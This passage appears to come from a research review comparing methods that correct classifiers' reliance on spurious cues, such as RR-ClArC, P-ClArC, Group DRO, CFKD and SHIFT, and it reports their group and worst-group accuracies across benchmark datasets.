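With true labels, RR-ClArC, which changes the loss rather than the representation, had a higher average group accuracy than Group DRO on eight of the nine datasets. P-ClArC, which edits the representation, beat Group DRO on six by the same measure. On worst-group accuracy, P-ClArC and Group DRO each did better on four datasets and tied on one. With SpRAy labels, Group DRO and RR-ClArC had nearly the same mean worst-group accuracy (48.7% and 48.4%), and P-ClArC was behind at 41.1%. CFKD, which changes the training data, performed best overall.

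Editing representations therefore has no clear advantage under equal supervision, even in a comparison that put Group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. It has none on the standard benchmarks either, though those figures come from different networks. The projections of Gupta and colleagues did worse than Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the single-weight edit matched DFR on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

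Other independent benchmarks, including one by Yang and colleagues from 2023, have often given mixed results, according to Delzer and Bender. To their knowledge, none of these benchmarks included CFKD or RR-ClArC, the two methods that did best in their own study, so other researchers still need to test both.

Garg and colleagues studied only images and left language to future work. For text, Marks and colleagues compared an edit, SHIFT, with balanced training data on the same biographies. SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the classifier trained on balanced data, though people who already knew the cue helped with the edit.
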